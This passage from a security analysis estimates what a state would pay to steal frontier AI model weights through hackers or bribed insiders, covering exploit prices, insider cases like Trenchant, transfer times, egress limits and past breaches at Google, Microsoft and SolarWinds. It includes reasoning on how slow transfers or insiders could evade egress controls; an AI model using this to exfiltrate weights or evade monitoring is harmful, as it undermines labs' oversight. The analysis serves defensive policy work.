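A lab keeps its weights on servers, though, and exploits for business equipment are much cheaper. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, the same for one that turns limited access to a Linux machine into full control, and $500,000 for one that breaks out of a virtual machine into the server running it. TrendAI thinks firewall and router exploits are underpriced for the access they give, and calls them "affordable enough to burn". It knows this market first-hand because it runs a bug-buying programme,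 but it also sells security and so has a reason to stress the danger. Nevo thought the specialised software that labs use to train and run models was especially insecure, but none of the prices TrendAI collected cover it.

### From a list price to the cost of an operation

Exploits can sell for more or less than their list prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation, reports that brokers have paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums. It gets the date of one prison sentence wrong, so its figures need some care. One firm told Ablon and Bogart, for their RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), that it charged three to five times the prices on a well-known published list. Others in the trade told them that sellers often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them.

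Confirmed payments are rarer. According to the compilation, the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 for a way into one iPhone, and the NSA budgeted $25.1 million in 2013 to buy flaws from outside suppliers.

The labour behind an exploit may cost much less than the exploit sells for. Ablon and Bogart studied a private team's records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Once the team had a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. It finished 71% of them within a month, though the slowest took 955 days. Other exploit writers told the researchers that finding a flaw took about a month on average. With a salary of $150,000 and overheads of 40%, a working day costs about $805 (1.4 × $150,000 / 261). The two steps together take about 37 working days, so the labour costs roughly $30,000.

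That figure is nearly ten years old and leaves out the cost of test equipment and of searches that find nothing. One broker offered up to $1.5 million for an iPhone exploit chain in 2016, and Crowdfense has since offered $5 million to $7 million, which suggests that phones, at least, have become harder to break into.

Leaked papers from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, give a better idea of what a state pays for a complete intrusion, because the fees cover the hackers' work as well as their tools. The compilation lists fees of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox and $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. Breaking into a frontier lab would presumably cost far more, since a lab is better defended than most inboxes and the thief has to get a very large file out.

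If a state bought the three server exploits above at Crowdfense's prices, it would pay $700,000. If it also had ten hackers target a lab for a year, they would cost $2.1 million at Ablon and Bogart's rate of $210,000 each, including overheads. The exploits would then make up a quarter of the $2.8 million total. The team size is a guess, but the people in a long operation could easily cost more than the exploits.

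Attackers don't need to buy a zero-day from a broker when their targets are slow to install updates. In February 2025, the software company Ivanti fixed a flaw in a remote-access product that many companies use. TrendAI says that a state-linked group began exploiting the flaw three to four weeks later, against customers who had not installed the fix.

### What reuse saves, and what it risks

RAND argues that prices also matter less to a state that can reuse tools it already has. One more attack then adds much less to its spending than the full cost. The US defence department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. Most of that money goes on staff and tools that these governments would pay for even if they never attacked an AI lab.

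States can also get zero-days without buying them. One way is through reporting rules like China's. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a capable group can also hack into the channels researchers use to report flaws to software makers, which gives it a steady supply of other people's discoveries.

Reuse is more valuable if exploits last, and many do. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the average exploit survived 6.9 years before somebody outside the team found and published the flaw, and half lasted at least five years. But a quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and those the team had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. A chain of exploits is more fragile because it fails when any essential part fails. If the risk of discovery is constant over time, as Ablon and Bogart model it, a chain of four independent exploits would last 6.9 / 4, or about 1.7 years, on average.

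Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the sample small and possibly unusual, and notes that it measures public disclosure, so it cannot show how often rival intelligence services find the same flaw in secret. The averages also combine heavily used exploits with unused ones. This matters because each use gives a defender a chance to notice the attack, work out how it was done and get the flaw fixed.

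The loss can spread beyond one exploit. According to Ablon and Bogart, after researchers learned that Stuxnet had relied on flaws in how Windows handles fonts, so many of them looked for similar flaws that they nearly eliminated the whole class. In 2026 Google revealed that it had found Coruna, a sophisticated iPhone-hacking toolkit, in a series of attacks over the previous year. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that an American military contractor probably built these tools for Western spies, and that Russian spies and Chinese criminals ended up using them too.

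The expected cost of using an exploit is the chance that a defender discovers it during the operation multiplied by what losing it would cost the attacker. If that loss equals the purchase price, a 10% chance of discovery makes the average cost per use $700,000 for a $7 million exploit chain and $10,000 for a $100,000 firewall exploit. The loss can be much higher than the purchase price if a state is using the same chain against twenty other targets and would lose access to all of them.

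Using a rare exploit chain risks losing it, so a state has good reason not to use one on ordinary targets. That risk is a poor reason to leave a frontier lab alone, because weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce would justify an expected loss of $700,000. The state also doesn't have to risk an expensive exploit if cheap ones are enough to get in.

A shortage of skilled people may limit attackers more than a shortage of tools. RAND says that even the most advanced states seldom carry out operations of the highest class. A team that spends a year attacking an AI lab cannot spend that year attacking a foreign defence ministry, and brokers' price lists don't reflect this trade-off.

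The marginal-cost argument also applies to recruitment. Intelligence services already have front companies, ways to move money, and officers who find and handle agents, so approaching one more employee adds little to their budget. RAND's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust price comparisons, but it doesn't show that hacking is cheaper for a state.

### What insiders have been paid

Even famous spies have sold secrets for modest sums. Moscow paid Aldrich Ames of the CIA about $2.5 million over nine years, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI about $1.4 million in cash, bank deposits and diamonds over two decades. Some insiders ask for much less. The Justice Department's *Engineer at Defense Contractor who Sold Satellite Secrets* describes Gregory Justice, who stole satellite information from his employer and sold it for a few thousand dollars to a man he thought was a Russian intelligence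 officer.

Criminals have offered large sums too. In 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian visiting the United States, offered a worker at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network.

These figures come from insiders who were caught, and more careful ones might have earned more or less. The figures also leave out the recruiting side's costs, including its officers' salaries and failed recruitment attempts.

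### The Trenchant case

The closest recent parallel to the theft of weights happened at Trenchant, a company that sells exploits to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian executive there, had once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) reports that he contacted a Russian broker under a false name in April 2022 and signed a first contract for about $240,000. The details prosecutors gave in court about the broker match Operation Zero.

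Williams sold eight exploit components over the next three years. The contracts promised him more than $4 million, but he received $1.3 million, according to the Justice Department. The broker limited its risk by paying in stages. A June 2025 contract promised $300,000 first and two later payments of $100,000. Other contracts made payment depend on whether the code worked and kept working.

The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Williams admitted the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. The buyer paid less than 4% of that. The $35 million figure started as Williams's own estimate, and the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, L3Harris. The buyer paid far less than either amount, an average of $162,500 per component, and didn't need a research team or a way into Trenchant's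 network.

Hacking that network from abroad would have been difficult, because Trenchant kept its sensitive code on computers with no internet connection. Williams had authorised access and carried the code out on a portable drive. When the company learned in October 2024 that some of its tools had leaked, it put him in charge of the internal investigation. It later fired one of his subordinates over the leak. Williams kept selling after the FBI interviewed him, and confessed in August 2025 when agents confronted him with evidence.

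This is strong evidence that a foreign buyer can get a well-guarded file from an insider for a small fraction of its value. It also complicates the comparison between the two routes, because the insider was selling hacking tools. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. One dishonest employee at an exploit company can make it cheaper to hack many other targets, which could include AI labs.

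### Would a rich employee take a bribe?

Many employees of frontier labs hold shares that would be worth far more than most of the payments above. This might protect the labs, since an employee who could lose $10 million has little reason to risk it for $1 million.

A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose an employee would lose *L* if caught, including shares, future earnings and whatever value they put on staying out of prison, and would also have to give up the bribe. If they think the chance of getting caught is *q*, the bribe *B* is worth taking only when

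*B* > *qL* / (1 − *q*).

With *L* at $10 million and *q* at 30%, the bribe has to exceed $4.3 million. If the employee thinks the chance of being caught is only 5%, about $530,000 is enough. Confidence in getting away with it can therefore cancel out much of the deterrent effect of a large shareholding. A criminal gang might not have $4.3 million to risk, but a state would find it cheap compared with the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

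The Williams case shows that high pay does not always prevent insider theft. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* that he earned more than $2.25 million from his job while he was stealing, so his job paid him more than the broker did. Prosecutors said he wanted a bigger home and a better lifestyle. Williams blamed anxiety, burnout, years of depression and money troubles, according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. He had a reason to offer a sympathetic explanation, but the two accounts could both be true, since people with high incomes can still be short of money.

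The size of the payment matters less, or not at all, to insiders with other motives. The Justice Department said that John Rowe, a contractor with decades of experience on American defence programmes, had tried to pass secrets to a supposed foreign agent "out of spite". A judge sentenced him to more than ten years in prison. Nevo mentioned extortion and ideology alongside bribery. An employee who believes that no company should control a powerful model might leak the weights for nothing, and a large shareholding would do little to change that belief. An employee might also steal the weights without payment if a foreign intelligence service threatened relatives abroad.

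An insider like Williams may cost a spy agency little money but take a long time to recruit. Williams himself approached the broker, Operation Zero, but an agency cannot arrange for a volunteer to turn up at the right lab. If nobody volunteers, it has to look for a suitable employee and build trust, with no guarantee of success. A hacking team can at least start when told to, although it may also work for months and fail.

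### Who gets caught

The worker whom Kriuchkov approached reported the offer to Tesla, which told the FBI. Agents arrested Kriuchkov in August 2020, within about six weeks of his first contact with the worker. His associates lost their operative and alerted Tesla without gaining anything.

A recruiter who is turned down can try someone else, but each approach might be reported, so the recruiter can't simply work through the staff list. Suppose 10% of the employees approached would agree, 30% would report it, and the rest would refuse and keep quiet. The chance of finding a willing employee before anyone reports the recruiter would then be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. Nobody knows the real percentages at AI labs, and a good recruiter would choose people who seemed likely to agree.

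RAND answers that a recruiter can hide who they are and whom they work for. The Trenchant case partly supports this. Williams dealt with a broker online under a false name, and his lawyer told the court that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the Russian government would get the tools. A commercial middleman like this shields the final customer, and an officer who stays abroad cannot be arrested in the United States.

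Hiding a state's role does more to shield it from blame than to keep the operation from failing. If an employee reports a generous stranger, the lab can tighten its controls without knowing who sent the stranger. A recruited employee could also confess later. After Williams pleaded guilty, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its head, Sergey Zelenyuk. Sanctions may be tolerable for a Russian company that already sells to the Russian government, but they would matter more to a firm with Western customers.

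Investigators can hide their identity too. Justice and Rowe both wrongly thought they were dealing with a foreign agent. A would-be seller at a lab can't easily tell a real buyer from an undercover officer, so a sensible one would assume a higher chance of getting caught and, by the formula above, want more money.

Hackers who work for a state from its own territory seldom face arrest, because their government will not hand them over. Italian police did arrest Xu Zewei, a Chinese man whom American prosecutors accuse of hacking for his government, in July 2025, but only after he had travelled to Milan. When most state hackers are exposed, the victim shuts them out and software makers fix the flaws they used. Their government may face accusations or sanctions, but it keeps its staff and can send them to try again.

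An attacker who expects to need several attempts is therefore clearly less exposed when hacking than when recruiting insiders. The difference is smaller when a suitable insider volunteers, because the buyer doesn't have to approach anyone and the seller takes most of the risk. Williams, for example, is serving 87 months in prison, while his buyers remain out of reach in Russia.

### How AI is changing the price of hacking

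In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was unsure how much the model helped find flaws in practice.

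Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit takes 37 working days, about 21 to find the flaw and 16 to write the exploit. If AI did all the writing for free but didn't help with the search, the labour cost would fall from about $30,000 to $17,000. That saving would be useful, but it would not greatly change a state's budget. The cost would fall further if AI could also find flaws reliably. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that AI is starting to produce valid, exploitable findings at machine speed, and Sophos expects it to get better at spotting chains that are hard to see. Sophos sells security products, but it has also paid outside researchers for flaws for eight years.

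State hackers were using AI before Mythos Preview existed. TrendAI examined data from the computer of a hacker, probably aligned with China, whose files became public in August 2025. The browsing history showed heavy use of AI services that translate code between programming languages, along with general chatbots and code review tools. TrendAI suggests the translation may have helped hide old malware from detection software. These were ordinary public services, so restricting the most capable models still leaves attackers with some AI help.

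Defenders gain from the same abilities, but only after someone has checked a finding, written a fix and installed it. Sophos expects AI to produce more worthless bug reports as well as more good ones, which someone has to sort through. The customers whom hackers attacked through the Ivanti flaw had already had three to four weeks to install a fix. If AI lets an attacker turn a published fix into a working attack within hours, a delay like that becomes much more dangerous.

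Frontier labs are in a better position than most defenders because they can use their strongest models on their own code before anyone else has them. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill, which gives some idea of how long this head start lasts. A lab still has to wait for its cloud providers and other suppliers to fix the flaws in their products.

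If defenders fix vulnerabilities faster, stockpiled exploits could become less valuable even as exploits become cheaper to write. At $30,000 and an average life of 6.9 years, an exploit costs about $4,300 in labour per year of use. If AI halved the labour but defenders using AI cut the average life to one year, the cost would rise to $15,000 a year. RAND's marginal-cost argument would then be somewhat weaker, because a state could not reuse each tool for as long. The price lists that TrendAI collected predate Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

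AI affects the cost of hacking much more than the price of a bribe. If it helps attackers more than defenders, hacking becomes cheaper relative to recruiting insiders. If labs and their suppliers can fix flaws faster than attackers find new ones, spy agencies will have more reason to look for insiders.

### Ranges and their uncertainty

Either route costs a state little compared with the value of the weights. Cost estimates for hacking are based on more data than those for insiders, but most of that data comes from easier targets than a frontier lab.

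| Cost to the attacker | Range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a firewall, server or virtual machine | $50,000 to $500,000 | Offers collected by TrendAI, which may differ from real sales |
| Exploit chain for a phone | $2 million to $20 million | Advertised maximums, from Apple's award to Operation Zero's offer |
| Labour for one exploit | About $30,000 | Leaves out failed searches; data from 2002 to 2016 |
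| Complete intrusion by a contractor | $10,000 to $75,000 | i-Soon's fees for easier targets |
| Useful life of an exploit | 1.5 to 9.5 years for the middle half | One private team's exploits, before recent AI |
| Payment to an insider | A few thousand dollars to $2.5 million | Known cases only; leaves out the recruiter's own costs |
| Bribe for an employee with $10 million to lose | $530,000 to $4.3 million | Invented example; depends on the perceived risk of capture |
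| Time to find a willing insider | None, if one volunteers, to years | No data for AI labs |
| Prison for a convicted insider | 5 years to life | Says nothing about insiders who escape detection |

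## Does the size of the weights favour insiders or hackers?

Insiders and hackers both have to get a very large file out of the lab. Some people think this favours insiders, because an employee could carry it out on a pocket drive, while a hacker has to send it over a network the lab can monitor.

### How long a transfer takes

A model's size in bytes is the number of its parameters (its individual weights) times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by 8. A trillion parameters take up one terabyte at 8 bits each and two terabytes at 16 bits. The transfer time is the size in bits divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so transferring it at 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

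Companies that release open models publish their sizes. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion. Closed labs do not publish theirs, but Anthropic's February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". The figure of three terabytes for a closed model in the last row of the table is only a guess.

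| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 megabits | At 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 8 bits | 0.67 TB | 1.5 hours | 15 hours | 62 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16 bits | 0.81 TB | 1.8 hours | 18 hours | 75 days |
| A trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Imagined closed model | 3 TB | 6.7 hours | 2.8 days | 278 days |

A gigabit a second, the speed of a fast home connection, is slow for a data centre. The size of the weights alone would therefore delay a hacker by only a few hours if the lab didn't limit or monitor its outgoing traffic.

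### Can an insider just carry the file out?

Shops sell pocket-sized drives that hold four terabytes, enough for any model in the table. An employee who plugged one into the right machine, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant, would create no network traffic for the lab to notice.

Few employees of an AI lab could do the same, because the weights are in data centres and most researchers work somewhere else. Even at SL2, RAND recommends that weights stay on servers and never on laptops. To copy the weights onto a pocket drive at a desk, a researcher would first have to download them, and that transfer would be as large and as easy to notice as a hacker's.

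Technicians who replace failed disks handle the machines, but they generally have no permission to read the weights. RAND also recommends that labs encrypt stored weights at SL2, so a stolen disk would be useless without the key. At SL3 the lab would search its data centres for unauthorised devices about once a month, and at SL4 it would ban phones and USB sticks near the machines. A pocket drive therefore gives a real advantage only to an insider who can both read the weights and reach the hardware, and a well-run lab has very few such people.

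### Would anyone notice a long transfer?

AI labs move so much data in ordinary work that a theft may not show up in total traffic. A lab that sends a new one-terabyte model to 50 groups of servers moves 50 terabytes that day, and a thief's copy would add only 2%. If the lab separates traffic between its own sites from traffic to everywhere else, a terabyte going to an unknown address should stand out. Anthropic says it has technical controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

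A patient hacker could also accept a slow transfer. The SolarWinds hackers' 14 months would have been long enough to move any model in the table at 1 megabit a second. But a slower transfer gives the lab more time to discover the theft. If the lab has a 1% chance of discovering it on any given day, a 93-day transfer has a 39% chance of finishing (0.99^93), and a 278-day transfer has a 6% chance. The hacker's real odds may be better, since a slow transfer is probably harder to notice than a fast one.

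The model also gets older during the transfer. Open models are only a few months behind in hacking skill, so a thief who took nine months might end up with a model no better at hacking than one anybody could download. A thief who wants a lead over rivals therefore has a strong reason to hurry.

### Past thefts of similar size

Insiders have taken large amounts of data before. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took secret material home for up to two decades before his arrest in 2016. Prosecutors conservatively estimated that the devices they seized from him held 50 terabytes. That figure covers everything on the devices, so he may have stolen much less, and prosecutors never showed that he passed any of the stolen material on.

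The theft of the CIA's hacking tools is a closer parallel, because Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied a large collection in 2016 and gave it to WikiLeaks. An internal CIA review could only put the amount between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The agency did not realise it had lost anything until WikiLeaks began publishing the material about a year later. Copying even 180 gigabytes would have been conspicuous if anyone had been watching.

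Hackers have also stolen terabytes of data. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes about the F-35 fighter from contractors' computers. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, disputed the report and said it knew of no loss of classified information. According to the newspaper, the intruders did not reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection.

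The best-documented figure for how much data hackers have stolen comes from the security company Mandiant. It reported in 2013 that a Chinese group it called APT1 had taken 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months. That is an average of about 2 megabits a second, and at that rate a one-terabyte model would take about 46 days to steal. In 2018, the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes from a US Navy contractor, slightly less than the size of DeepSeek R1.

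These cases are too few, and too dependent on which thefts were discovered, to show which route handles large volumes better, but they do show that both insiders and hackers can steal a terabyte. APT1, however, took many separate files, each probably of some use to it. A hacker who gets only a small part of a model's weights before the lab cuts the connection probably doesn't have a working model, so an interrupted theft of weights is likely to be worth much less than an interrupted theft of documents.

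### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. The size of the weights then becomes a defence, because a rate that is ample for sending text can be far too slow for copying a model. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" egress limits on the secure systems that hold its weights. If someone uses an unusual amount of bandwidth, its security systems can block the traffic. The company expected the limits eventually to become so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights out before being detected.

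In its fuller report on the same safeguards, Anthropic called this control "experimental", whereas most of the others listed were standard practices. It also said that the work had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the egress limits now work. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, they are still among the ten controls Anthropic lists for its weights. But Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten and didn't identify which six. It also expects its systems to become harder to defend as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies, and each new site that holds the weights needs its own limit.

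For SL3, one option RAND proposes is to let researchers run their own code on the weights through a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, about nine times as fast as RAND thinks a person can read. Each researcher might also get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. If all 50 researchers used their full quotas to take pieces of a one-terabyte model, they would need 20 months. RAND advises labs to leave a wide margin by setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

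At SL4, the limit covers every continuous connection out of the protected system, and hardware enforces it, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth. RAND suggests a total of about 5% of the size of the weights per year, though it says the right figure needs more research. At that rate, a full copy would take about 20 years, however large the model.

At SL5, where the weights are on a completely isolated network, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any means, including drives and paper. For a one-terabyte model, this is looser than the SL4 limit, which would allow 50 gigabytes a year. But at SL5 several people have to review and approve anything that leaves, and any device used to carry data out must have capacity for no more than about a hundredth of the weights, which addresses the risk of someone taking them out on a pocket drive.

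### Do the limits work?

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some thought it was an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work. Others thought it would not stop thieves and would severely harm legitimate use.

Both sides could be right about different systems. A researcher who wants a few graphs and test scores can probably work within 400 kilobytes an hour, but one who needs to save large amounts of data about a model's inner workings might need more.

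Serving customers is much harder. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year allows about 1,600 bytes a second. If a token is about four bytes of text, that is 400 tokens a second, enough for about ten users who each receive 40 tokens a second. Compressing the text would help somewhat, and RAND would let a lab treat each server as a separate protected system with its own allowance. But a lab could hardly run a popular chatbot from a data centre whose servers all shared one limit.

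With 10,000 users at once, the same assumptions give 1.6 megabytes a second of legitimate text, or a terabyte in about a week. A limit that allows this much traffic would also let a thief take the model in about a week, if the thief could use the whole limit and nobody noticed. The lab then has to check what leaves as well as how much. Egress limits therefore look strong for research servers and for models that a lab keeps to itself, but much weaker for models on public sale. This helps defenders, since a state would probably most want an unreleased model.

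Anthropic has moved unevenly towards isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the prototypes' physical security. It has since added physical security at data centres to its goals, partly because it is building more of its own.

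### Which thief do the limits stop?

An egress limit caps how fast anyone can send data out of a network, so a hacker using a researcher's account can do so no faster than a dishonest researcher could. At a lab where staff can reach the weights only over the network, the limit therefore hinders insiders and hackers about equally, and the size of the weights favours neither.

A network limit hinders hackers more than insiders where some staff can reach the machines in person and the lab doesn't control what they carry. The gap is wider if the limit is built into hardware, because someone in the building might be able to replace a cable and a hacker abroad cannot. A lab that tightened its network limits but neglected physical security would make insiders relatively more attractive to a spy agency. Guards, searches and a ban on devices can remove most of the insiders' advantage.

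Insiders also benefit because full copies of the weights occasionally have to be moved, for example to a new data centre. Any useful egress limit would need an exception for these transfers, and the safety of that exception depends on the people who approve it. RAND's approval rule for full copies therefore matters as much as the speed of the cable. A dishonest administrator may already work with the approvers, whereas a hacker would have to deceive them from outside.

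On balance, the size of the weights gives insiders a modest advantage at a lab with good network limits but only ordinary physical security. It gives them little or no advantage at a lab where both protections are strong, or where both are weak, because a hacker can then take the file in hours.

### Research ideas are small

None of this protects research ideas. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that valuable ideas often lack a natural "size defense". They say the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

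Some ideas take up more space. A complete system for training a model can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but 50,000 lines of 40 characters come to only two megabytes. If outgoing data were limited to 5% of a one-terabyte model's size per year, the code could be copied out in about 21 minutes, while the weights would take 20 years.

Hackers can steal ideas from code, documents and internal messages, as the 2023 intruder at OpenAI did, but they cannot copy what a researcher has never written down. A rival can get that knowledge by recruiting the researcher, hiring them or listening to them talk. The study's 20 experts rated attacks through people, and attacks that exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Many leaks of this kind, such as an employee saying too much at a conference, would not count as insider attacks here.

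Stolen ideas can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model, because a rival with enough chips and skilled staff can apply them to several generations of its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A spy agency that recruits someone at a lab may therefore prefer to ask for ideas, which the employee can pass on without accessing the weights or carrying anything out of the building. Because ideas can be passed on this way, an employee's theft of trade secrets for a competitor is only weak evidence that employees could take a model.

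## State hacking campaigns against technology companies

The argument that outside hackers are the likelier route depends on states being able to break into well-defended companies and reach what those companies most want to protect. Since 2009, state hackers have broken into Google, Microsoft and several of the largest firms that run computer systems for other businesses. These companies all have large security teams, so their breaches are a better guide to the risk at a frontier lab than breaches at the ordinary organisations in Verizon's figures.

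### From Google's login code to Microsoft's signing key

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that hackers in China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. The same campaign, now known as Operation Aurora, targeted at least twenty other large companies, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). Google believed that one of the hackers' main goals was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that this attempt had largely failed. The hackers got into only two accounts and saw only subject lines and account details such as the creation date.

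The hackers had more success stealing source code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program*, which summarises a New York Times article, says the attack began with an instant message to a Google employee in China. The message linked to a malicious website that infected the employee's computer, and from there the hackers reached the computers of software developers at Google's headquarters. Over two days they copied the source code of the system that controls sign-in to almost all of Google's services. The New York Times's source called it one of Google's crown jewels, according to the Deccan Herald, which reprinted the article. The hackers do not appear to have stolen users' passwords, according to The Independent's *Google cyberattack 'hit password system'*. Google did not say in its statement how long the hackers had been in its systems.

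In 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558 attacked Microsoft's sign-in system with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key so that its other systems will trust it. Anyone who has the key can issue their own tokens. The key Storm-0558 had obtained should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, tokens signed with it also gave access to business and government mailboxes.

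The US Cyber Safety Review Board's official inquiry, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), links the group to the Chinese government. With the key and the flaw, the hackers could open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's hosted email service. They entered accounts at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion when the State Department detected it, about a month after the first known break-in. The department was able to detect it because it had paid for extra logs and written its own alert.

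The board called signing keys "the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels", so this theft is the best evidence that state hackers can get a technology company's most closely guarded secret. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including one in which an insider stole the key when the company created it. It found no evidence of an insider and considers one unlikely. Its leading hypothesis is that somebody mistakenly moved the key out of its secure environment and the hackers then took it through an engineer's account. When the board finished its review, Microsoft had not found a copy of the key outside that environment.

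The engineer had worked for Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had infected the engineer's computer before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer an account on its own network, and the hackers used that account between April and August 2021, so the theft was probably an external attack. If they took the key in those months, they had it for about two years before anyone found out.

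Google's researchers told the board they had linked the group behind Aurora to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558. Investigators also connect the group to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA, which lost the secret keys behind login devices used by tens of millions of people. If these links are right, the same hackers have been attacking login systems for about 14 years. Google told the board that the Aurora group had studied which engineers wrote the login code and where companies kept their keys. An attacker that patient could learn a great deal about how a lab stores its weights.

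### Getting in through suppliers

Other hackers have reached well-defended companies through the firms that serve them. In the Cloud Hopper campaign, Chinese hackers broke into companies that manage other companies' computers and used that access to enter the clients' networks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* names two alleged members of the group APT10 and dates its campaign against service providers to about 2014. China denies involvement, and the charges have never come to trial.

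*Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019) reports that the hackers hit at least eight service providers, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM and Fujitsu. The hackers often started by sending emails that tricked a provider's staff into revealing passwords or installing malware. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, suffered five attacks between 2014 and 2017, and in 2016 its security staff could see that the hackers were coming in through HPE.

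The hackers were difficult to remove. HPE's predecessor, Hewlett Packard, found malicious code on a server in 2012, and outside experts traced the infections back to at least January 2010. The company planned to remove all of the hackers' known footholds at once, but they came back, and the cycle continued for at least five years. More than once, the hackers copied whole directories of login details, which let them impersonate hundreds of employees, a number that a spy agency would have great difficulty recruiting.

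The value of the stolen data is much less clear. Ericsson could not always tell what the hackers were looking for. Sometimes they wanted project schedules, and once they were interested in product manuals, some of which were already public. One person who knew about the operation compared some of the intruders to "drunken burglars" who got lost and grabbed files at random. Huntington Ingalls, which builds submarines for the US Navy, said it was confident that it had lost no data through HPE. Cloud Hopper is therefore strong evidence that hackers can get in through suppliers, but weaker evidence that they can then find the most valuable data.

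In the SolarWinds campaign, hackers used a supplier's software to reach its customers. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. The hackers may have entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) dates the start of the campaign to September 2019. Investigators uncovered it in December 2020, so it went undetected for 15 to 23 months.

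Microsoft was one of the victims, and the hackers got in through a supplier. They began looking at its source code in late November 2020, and Microsoft (2021) says it had locked them out by early January. They downloaded code for small parts of Exchange, its email software, and of Azure, its cloud service, including some security and identity components. They never saw the vast majority of the company's code.

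Hackers were still reaching their targets through suppliers in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report by Google's incident investigators, describes a suspected Chinese group that broke into an online software provider and from there entered an American legal organisation and a government body, where it looked for files on national security and trade. Mandiant also found that hackers had searched companies' source code for passwords and keys, so stolen code can help them reach something more valuable.

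Supplier attacks are less common than the famous cases suggest. Mandiant traced only 5% of the 2025 intrusions with a known starting point to a break-in at another organisation, although it counts tampered software separately. Supplier attacks still matter a great deal to AI labs because some suppliers hold the weights. A hacker who breaks into a lab's cloud provider may already be on the network that serves the model. The board noted that the key stolen from Microsoft could also have given access to some of the company's other cloud applications.

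### How many attacks need a zero-day?

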